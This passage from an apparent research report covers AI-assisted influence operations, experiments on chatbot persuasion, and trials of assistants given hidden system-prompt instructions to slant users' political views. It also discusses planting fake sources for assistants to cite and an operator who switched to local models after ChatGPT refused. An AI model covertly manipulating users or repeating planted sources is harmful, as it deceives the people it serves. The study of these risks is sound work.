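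The institute rejected the allegations, according to The Jerusalem Post, but others have confirmed parts of the account. Fortune (2026) contacted a listed author who did not know the site was using her name, and noticed that some listed experts had died before the institute was founded. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list included at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine what connected them to the operators in Russia.

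The operators of "Dark Clark", the Russian operation in the October report, used an invented woman called Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. They hired researchers in the region and paid their salaries (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The researchers apparently did not know who employed them, and many of the center's more than 60 articles contained original research. The wider operation tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

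Dark Clark's most successful deception began with an email to schools. Its operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news site picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. Because of that reaction, OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first time it had given that rating.

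AI seems to have contributed little to this result. Bot Mutiny notes that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it for campaign material. However, they did have it write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few of the resulting claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. In their internal reports, the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI looked for outside evidence before accepting their claims.

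### What AI changes, and what it leaves difficult

Operators have used AI for much the same tasks since the first reports. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates news websites, used OpenAI's tools to translate articles and turn them into Facebook posts. Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, used the tools to write comments, fix website code and analyse social media. In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that operators were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. A year later it wrote that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

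Operators have not gained an audience through any of these uses. When OpenAI published its first set of influence cases in 2024, it saw no meaningful increase in the operations' engagement or reach from its services, according to Space War. Nimmo said in the NBC News story *Propagandists around the world keep trying to use ChatGPT* that OpenAI had not seen AI lead to "meaningful breakthroughs in their ability to build viral audiences". The Fish Food tweets fit that assessment.

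Operators' budgets also support this. The Rybar user asked ChatGPT to edit proposals for campaigns in Africa, with plans that included local agents and large public events. The most ambitious campaign would have cost up to $600,000 a year. By comparison, a cheap model could write the 100,000 posts in the referendum example for about $100.

Bogus Bylines is a partial exception, because fluent writing helped the operators get past editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do this a few years ago. Better text may do little for a fake account without followers, but it can get an operation's articles published where editors judge submissions by how they read.

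OpenAI also concludes from its 30 cases that operations that get into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the Breakout Scale makes it partly true by definition, since publication in mainstream media is enough for Category 4 no matter how few people read the article. View counts for the planted articles would be a better test.

These cases support the argument that an audience is harder to get than text, but they do not show whether outsiders can slant an assistant's answers.

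### Could an assistant cite these sources?

A fake institute or a planted article could also turn up when an assistant searches the web and steer its answer, but this is an inference from what the Burke operators built. OpenAI explains their website as a way to manufacture authority, hide where a message came from and build assets for later use. It does not suggest that they intended to influence assistants.

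The sovereignty index is an obvious candidate because the institute invented it, so anyone who asked an assistant about it before August 2026 was asking about a data void. Few people would have asked about it by name, but an assistant might also have found the index when someone asked how independent France or Germany is. Brandt reports that Meta found the operators had also tried to put fabricated research papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. An assistant could treat a paper on such a site as more reliable than a page on an unknown domain.

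Planted articles would also remove one of the outsider's main weaknesses, which is that its own websites are easy to block. A company that learns about the Pravda network can exclude its domains from search results, but excluding an established African newspaper over a few articles by Manuel Godsin would also remove everything else the newspaper publishes. The company would have to identify the individual articles, which takes more work and depends on someone having exposed the byline. Stop News went further and placed material on British websites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI first took these sites for partners of the operation. It lowered the operation's rating from Category 3 to Category 2 after the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers found that the operators had exploited technical flaws.

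However, a simpler explanation for all of these fronts is that they impress human editors, academics and politicians. Russian operators used such fronts before chatbots were popular. OpenAI compared the Social Research Center to a 2020 operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency. Much of the center's work was genuine research, which would not slant an assistant's answer even if quoted. Leaked Russian plans show that some operators think about what AI systems learn, but attributing that aim to these operators would take evidence such as a memo that mentions chatbots or a test of which pages assistants cite.

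### Operations that never appear in the reports

A provider can only catch people who use its own products, and operators have alternatives. In October 2025, the ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the same user returned about two weeks later and asked the model to polish a progress report on a campaign that followed much of the rejected plan. Other reports from this user mentioned tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run privately.

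This is what Musser's cost model predicts when propagandists have another model to switch to. The refusal did not stop the campaign, and social networks seem to have done it more damage. According to the user, they removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views. Banning an operator from ChatGPT can have just as little effect. "Nine—emdash Line", a Chinese campaign against the Philippine president and Hong Kong activists, kept part of its X network running after OpenAI closed its ChatGPT accounts.

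Some operators use several AI providers at once. The Godsin articles' author also used Google's Gemini. In July 2026, researchers found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, had paid for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. According to Lautman, OpenAI saw possible links between Politology and Dark Clark but could not establish that one organisation ran both. Each company sees only how an operation uses its own service, so it may underestimate what AI contributed to the rest.

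The cases that companies find are also not a random sample. Linvill said the Dark Clark operators' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut "helped get them caught". Operators who paste internal memos into an American chatbot may be careless in other ways, and more careful operators who run a model on their own computers may never appear in a report.

Takedown reports can't be used to estimate how often all operations fail, because nobody knows what share of failures and successes companies catch. Suppose that 10 out of 100 operations reach a large audience, and that companies catch 60% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. Their reports would describe 54 failures and 2 successes, a success rate of under 4% instead of the true 10%. The bias could also run the other way, because a popular operation attracts journalists and investigators. If companies caught 90% of the successes and still 60%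 of the failures, the reported rate would be about 14%.

Steering is even less likely to appear in these reports. Someone who plants pages for an assistant to find does not need an account with the company that runs it, so the company may have no suspicious user to ban or prompt to read. The evidence would be in the assistant's records, such as how often it cited a particular website, on which topics, and whether its answers changed after the site appeared. AI companies publish reports on misused accounts but have no similar routine for publishing these figures. Brandt wants AI companies to make threat reporting as regular as social media companies have made theirs, but reports about users who break the rules would still not cover outsiders who never log in.

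If a company covertly steered its own assistant, it would have to report either itself or a government that has power over it. The lack of takedown reports about slanted assistants is therefore weak evidence that nobody is slanting them.

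## Experiments with AI-written propaganda and openly persuasive chatbots

Takedown reports show what operators write but rarely whether anyone believed it. Experiments can measure belief by randomly choosing who gets a message and comparing those people with others who don't. Some experiments have tested AI-written articles, which is what direct generation produces, and others have tested chatbots instructed to change the user's mind. These chatbots are not covertly steered assistants, but covert steering and direct generation both depend on how much one message changes one person's views, and these experiments give the best estimates of that.

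### AI-written articles compared with real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, a survey of 8,221 American adults in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The team took six short articles from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had linked to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. They gave the model one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. Participants then rated claims, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

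Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. A little human work made GPT-3's articles about as persuasive as the originals. Two of the 18 generated articles failed to make the intended point, and leaving them out raised agreement to 45.6%. Better-written prompts produced 46.4% agreement. With better prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. However, the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles, while an operator would have to guess or run their own survey.

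GPT-3 is long outdated, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. Its large effects also need careful reading, because participants answered right after reading an article that asserted the claim, and many had probably never thought about Saudi funding for the wall. Agreeing with an unfamiliar claim is a much smaller change than switching one's vote.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. The GPT-3 study was one of them. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Individual results varied widely, and almost half of the participants came from the study that estimated the cost of chatbot persuasion per vote. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the newest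 model included was Claude 3.7. A model that only matches human writers is still useful to a propagandist because its text costs much less.

### Conversations designed to persuade

The largest study of persuasive chatbots is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), which *Science* published in December 2025. It collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, who talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for one of 707 political positions. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

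Talking to a model changed opinions more than reading its text. A conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for a 200-word message from the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial change.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because their sample was much larger, but even they found that a conversation is only about one and a half times as effective as a short text that someone reads.

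The study also measured which changes to a chatbot make it more persuasive.

| Change | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt to persuade | 2.3 |
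| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Adapting the arguments to the individual user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from its main body of text. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. A company can therefore considerably change how persuasive an assistant is without building a bigger model, perhaps unintentionally.

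Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on past conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. The researchers report that this raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. Kobi Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that "very small, widely-available models" can match large proprietary ones. An operator can therefore run a persuasive chatbot without a commercial provider, which might detect the campaign.

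The small gain from personalisation weakens one argument for steering assistants, which is that they know their users. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found no significant advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader. The later study was large enough to detect a benefit, but none of its three methods added more than one point. All three used the participant's initial opinion and the reasons given for it, and two also used nine further facts such as age and party. The experiment did not test an assistant that remembers months of conversations, which would have far more information about its user.

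### Facts persuade, but accuracy falls

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The models did worse than with the basic instruction when they recast the argument in terms of the user's moral values or used deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask people about their experiences and listen before they argue.

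The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in the conversations. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions they tested, and 75% among models with a commercial developer's post-training. A chatbot can produce relevant claims almost instantly, which few human persuaders could do.

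Most of the claims (81%) were rated more accurate than inaccurate, but claims were less accurate in the most persuasive settings. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model runs out of true claims and starts making claims up.

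The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the best model, prompt, post-training and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

False claims may be a by-product of this method rather than the reason it works. Across all the conversations, inaccurate claims were not associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The researchers also told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This test is weaker evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

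Inaccurate claims are riskier for an assistant's owner than for a propagandist with disposable accounts. But if persuasion depends more on the number of claims than on whether they are false, an owner could have the assistant select true facts that favour one side. Rand told Waldron that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". An outsider could plant pages full of specific claims for the assistant to repeat.

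### Three elections and a ballot measure

Most of those 707 positions were on policy questions, about which many people have no firm view. A companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested whether chatbots could persuade voters about candidates in real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots had instructions to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the participant's views while arguing for one candidate.

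The American experiment had 2,306 participants and took place two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The conversations lasted about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Waldron reports that the larger effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This comparison is indirect because the advertisements were tested in separate experiments with different participants.

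The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. The Canadian experiment had 1,530 participants in the week before the April 2025 election, and the Polish experiment had 2,118 in the two weeks before the presidential election that May. About one participant in ten in these two countries changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they had already heard a lot about both candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which voters were easier to persuade about less familiar candidates.

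The researchers also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure with 500 participants, according to Lisa Argyle's *Science* commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. A ballot measure resembles the imaginary vote on the port more than a presidential race does, though a state measure still gets more news coverage than a town's decision.

Facts mattered here too, as the Canadian chatbot's effect fell by more than half when researchers stopped it from citing facts and data, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained when researchers contacted participants again weeks later.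 This is slightly less than in the British study, and both figures are below the 50% assumed in the referendum example.

Participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that it would try to persuade them. Such a warning might put people on their guard, in which case a hidden slant would work better. But a chatbot that openly supports a candidate can argue for several turns, while a covertly steered assistant has to sound neutral. A field experiment directly compares overt and hidden persuasion.

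Evidence also suggests that a message's content matters more than its apparent source. Waldron describes a third study, in which a chatbot weakened people's conspiracy beliefs even when they thought it was a human expert. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result in its title. If persuasion depends mostly on the arguments, an assistant's reputation may help a propagandist more by attracting users than by making each answer more convincing.

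### Newer models and campaign advertisements

The models in the British study date from May 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models on 19,145 participants in August and November 2025. The chatbots argued about two American policies, a $15 federal minimum wage and lower in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some participants instead watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the tuition policy. Chen and colleagues counted how many people supported each side, so their results cannot be compared with points on a 100-point scale.

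The video raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, while the four chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots increased opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so the researchers adjusted a result from their earlier study to estimate that the video would have increased opposition by 5.9 points. The earlier study found no significant difference between a chatbot and human advertisements.

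In November, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The estimates are imprecise and cover only two issues, though the models ranked in a similar order in August. The companies' safeguards rarely stopped the models from arguing their assigned side, and Chen and colleagues recorded only one conversation with a refusal across both experiments.

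Supplying more facts may not always make a chatbot more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to supply facts as Hackenburg and colleagues, but found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Across 4,790 conversations, naming sources or giving numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Urging the user to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest association. These correlations may not show what caused the change, since a chatbot may suggest a petition once the user already seems convinced. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may depend on the model, and an owner would have to test its own assistant to find out what works.

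### Assistants with no instructions to persuade

The effect of a slanted answer also depends on how an ordinary answer would have changed the user's views. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed a set of policy proposals, such as tax reform or rules for chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. The models acted as discussion partners and had no instruction to favour a side.

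About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0–10 scale, individual opinions changed by an average of 0.94 on questions about American politics and 1.30 on questions about AI. These averages count movement in either direction, so they don't amount to 9 and 13 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale. If two people each move one point in opposite directions, the average change is one, even though the group's average opinion stays the same. Some people would also have given a slightly different answer the second time without any conversation.

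The researchers compared the net changes with those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. Across the 65 proposals, the net change in opinion after people talked to a model tended to be in the same direction as in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern. Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

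The effect of steering an assistant should therefore be measured against the ordinary answer the user would otherwise have received. If that answer would already have moved the user towards the port, a slant in the port's favour adds less than a comparison with no conversation suggests. If it would have moved the user against the port, for instance by explaining the flood study, the slant adds more because it also prevents that change. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with no persuasive conversation, so their 10 points cannot simply go into the formula as the effect of a slanted answer.

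The six models had very similar effects on opinion, but participants rated them differently. They rated conversations with GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures, and found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable. Users' impressions may therefore be a poor guide to how an assistant is influencing them.

### Finding people to talk to

In all these chatbot experiments, the researchers chose the topic and recruited the participants, usually for pay. The results measure the effect of a conversation, but not how many conversations an operator could get people to have. Once people started talking, many were willing to continue. Participants in the British study could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, and 72% of those in *DeliberationBench* enjoyed the discussion. Getting people to start is the hard part, and Rand also described it to Waldron as a high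 bar.

In the referendum example, owner steering has a total effect of 180,000 person-points. Suppose an openly persuasive chatbot moves each user by 10 points and 40% of the change lasts, so each conversation adds 4 person-points. Matching owner steering would then take 45,000 conversations. In the Meta advertising experiment, fewer than one viewer in a hundred went on to have a real conversation. At that rate, about 5 million people would have to see the advertisement. This assumes that the volunteers are as easy to persuade as paid participants.

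An assistant's owner already has users and does not need to recruit them, but cannot assign them a topic. Usage records would be needed to find out how often they bring up politics. Users who do may also differ from the people in these experiments. Someone who asks about the port may be undecided and want information, or may already have strong views and want arguments for them.

The experiments also show how much the case for steering depends on attention. The referendum example assumed that a slanted answer has 20 times the effect of one view of a post, 2 points against 0.1. These results don't suggest that the assistant's words are 20 times as persuasive. A single answer is more like the 200-word message than the nine-minute conversation, and even the conversation was only about one and a half times as effective as the message. Most of the assumed gap must come from people reading answers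 they asked for but scrolling past unsolicited posts.

If people read posts as carefully as participants read the message, each view might have an effect of 1.3 points, and a million views would produce about 670,000 person-points, far more than owner steering. The two methods would have equal total effects at 0.36 points per view, a little under a fifth of the effect of a slanted answer. Research on television advertising suggests that a view has a much smaller effect than that, which would make owner steering more effective, but a long article that a loyal audience reads to the end could exceed 0.36 points per view.

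## Experiments with secretly steered assistants

The chatbots in the previous experiments argued openly with people who had agreed to a discussion. A covertly steered assistant has to work without that agreement. Its owner can have it insert remarks nobody asked for, such as praise for the port's new jobs when a user wants help with a CV, or have it wait until someone asks about the port and then slant the answer.

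A political remark inserted into an unrelated conversation can reach almost any user, but it has to be brief and may look out of place. In May 2025, for example, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. A slanted answer to a political question reaches only people who ask one, but they want to read the answer and have no reason to find the subject odd. Researchers have tested both methods, and the slanted answers influenced people more.

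### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

In late 2026, several writers pointed to a gap between how persuasive chatbots were in studies and the influence observed elsewhere. Simon (2026) argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of such influence outside studies. A week later, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) reported a field experiment that measured the gap directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

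The researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a chatbot platform built for the study. It had web search, voice and other usual features, and ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. Fewer than one in a thousand signed up. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do ordinary tasks on the platform, such as planning trips, so that they would get used to it and trust it. Average trust rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

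The researchers then divided 3,160 of these users at random, giving 1,422 a secretly steered assistant for eight weeks and the rest an unmodified one. They also assigned 632 of those with the unmodified assistant to have one openly persuasive conversation as part of the final survey, which 514 of them answered. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

A hidden addition to the system prompt steered the assistant to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, it fits into conversations about jobs and money, and some AI developers have an interest in promoting it. The assistant had instructions to add one or two sentences about UBI at most once per conversation, and only if the subject fit. A second model checked the remarks and cut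 closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the steered group to see a mention of UBI at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all users an economics story in the platform's daily news digest and suggested questions about the economy and personal finance on its home page. By the end, 60% of the steered group had seen a mention of UBI. At the earlier pace, this would have taken 11 more weeks.

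The assistant would have had even fewer chances to influence users on most other political topics. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of the platform's conversations and everyday money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

| Effect, with 95% interval | Eight weeks of hidden steering | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, in SD | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
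| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effect of hidden steering on attitudes was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test. The effect on support for a payment of $1,500 a month, which the researchers treated as a hypothetical vote, was not significant. The data are compatible with no effect on the vote, but also with a gain of 3.7 points, which would decide many elections. Seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the effect was so small, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

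### From people assigned to people exposed

The 0.034 SD effect is an average over everyone in the steered group, including people whose assistant never mentioned UBI. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who received the message. Assignment to the steered group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. This is lower than 60% because some mentions of UBI didn't argue that side. Remarks against UBI, in particular, often began by acknowledging its benefits.

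If the steering affected only people who received an argument, they must account for the whole effect:

effect per person exposed = effect per person assigned ÷ share exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The published estimate is 0.068 (interval 0 to 0.136), which is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of hidden steering. Lack of exposure explains a factor of two, and the remaining factor of five comes from a weaker effect on people who did receive the message.

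One reason is that participants with steered assistants received little material about UBI. In a typical steered conversation that mentioned UBI, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing also favoured the open conversation, because its participants answered the survey immediately afterwards, while a remark inserted by a steered assistant might have been weeks old. Among people who had given the assistant an opportunity to bring up UBI in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect per person exposed was 0.14 SD. This is consistent with an effect that fades quickly, but these people were not a random group, and the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance.

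The effect was also no larger among people who were expected to give the assistant more openings for persuasion. Velez and colleagues predicted the number of openings from each person's conversations in the first four weeks. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest.

The effect per person exposed is about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Exposed users had nearly three persuasive conversations each, so if the effects add up, each conversation contributed a little under 1 point that lasted to the end of the trial. This is fairly close to the referendum example, which assumed 2 points per slanted answer, half of which lasts. The agreement is partly luck, because the interval around the trial's estimate extends down to zero and the trial tested inserted remarks instead of answers.

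### Slanting the answers to questions people ask

A shorter experiment on the same platform, run before the UBI trial began, came closer to testing slanted answers. For nine days in July 2026, the assistant had one of two hidden instructions that applied only when a user brought up social media. One was to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms unless the user raised them, and steer web searches towards favourable studies. The other was to give a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant but did not tell them that it might be taking a side.

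The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, about five times the effect of the UBI remarks. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101 SD. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was down to 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

The balanced version stands in for an ordinary answer and serves as the baseline for measuring the effect of steering. The slant mostly changed people's beliefs about the evidence. They became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people or that scientists consider social media harmful. Their views on banning it for children under 16 barely changed. The researchers did not preregister this sub-study, meaning they had not published their analysis plan beforehand.

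At 30 points per standard deviation, 0.168 SD is about 5 points. In the referendum example, 180,000 slanted answers at 5 points each would total 900,000 person-points at first, 540,000 after three weeks and about 150,000 after nine. Because the effect fades, an owner who wanted to influence a vote would do best to start shortly before it. Even the nine-week total is three times the 50,000 person-points for direct generation in the same example, though the effect after nine weeks might be zero.

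*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, were asked to learn about obscure political topics by questioning a chatbot. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, had a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or neither. Participants used it much like a search engine, and in about 81% of first questions they just asked what the topic was.

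On two topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans in the conservative direction. The odds of a larger shift that way were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot. The liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one on those topics, because the neutral one also moved people in both parties in the same direction.

In a second task, participants acted as mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They showed the chatbot their plan and could revise it after reading the chatbot's comments. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques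 as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as security or fairness.

These changes are large, and several features of the experiment favoured large changes. The topics were unfamiliar, participants had to send at least three messages, and the researchers measured opinions straight afterwards. The estimates are also imprecise, because only about 50 people from each party used each version. But apart from being paid, the participants were in much the same position as somebody who asks an assistant about an obscure ballot measure.

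### Is the small effect reassuring?

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. Their main trial supports this for inserted remarks. The social media result fits less well, because the slant was hidden and still had a clear effect. They treat that experiment as similar to open persuasion because they directed people to the topic. But in ordinary use, a news story or an approaching vote can also lead people to ask an assistant about a topic, and its owner can benefit without revealing anything.

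The choice of topic makes the main result hard to generalise. Velez and colleagues chose UBI as an issue on which opinions should be easy to shift, so they expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. However, their instruction was deliberately restrained and did not favour particular sources. They note that slanted sources could have a larger effect, which matters most for outsiders. They also did not retrain the model to be more persuasive, although such retraining added several points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

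Payment probably inflated the exposure, since people who must hold ten conversations a week to earn $4 are likely to talk to an assistant more than they otherwise would. The researchers also changed the home page to bring up economics. Participants may also have been more guarded because they knew they were in a study and had agreed that they might see persuasive material. Four weeks is a short time to learn to trust an assistant, compared with the years some people have used ChatGPT.

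The most serious objection is that inserted remarks, despite their weak effect on each person, can have a larger total effect because they reach more people. An effect of 0.034 SD is about 1 point on a 100-point scale. Across all ten million users in the referendum example, it would total about 10 million person-points, more than 50 times the total for an owner who waits for people to ask. Inserted remarks reached 60% of users in the trial, while the example assumes that only 2% ask about the referendum.

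That total is too high for several reasons. The assistant in the trial argued against each user's view, whereas a propagandist wants everyone to move the same way. People who already agree have little room to move. About 40% of participants opposed UBI or were neutral at the start. Opponents moved 0.057 SD towards it, so a campaign for UBI that affected only this 40% would average about 0.02 SD over all users. A referendum on a topic such as judicial appointments would also give the assistant far fewer chances to steer a conversation than UBI does, and ordinary users would have fewer conversations than the participants did. If these two differences cut exposure to a tenth, and the effect fell in proportion, about 700,000 person-points would remain. That is still more than the owner's 180,000 in the example, though the true effect could be zero.

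Inserting remarks on that scale would be hard to hide. Users in the steered group had about 65 conversations each, and UBI came up in roughly one in thirty. With ten million users, that rate would produce more than 20 million conversations containing an argument the user hadn't asked for, and users could save and publish them. Auditors could also ask the same questions regularly and check whether the answers become more political. Slanting answers to questions about the referendum carries less risk of exposure, because those answers are expected to discuss it.

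Velez and colleagues say that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. The same is true of almost any channel with enough users, so the comparison with propaganda depends on whether a post or advertisement could reach the same people as cheaply. The researchers note that their effect of 0.034 SD is comparable to that of campaign advertisements on how favourably people see a candidate. An owner who inserts remarks therefore gets roughly the effect of an advertising campaign without buying airtime, but risks the product's reputation.

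### Writing assistants with an opinion

People also use language models to help them write, and the sentence endings these models suggest can be slanted. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

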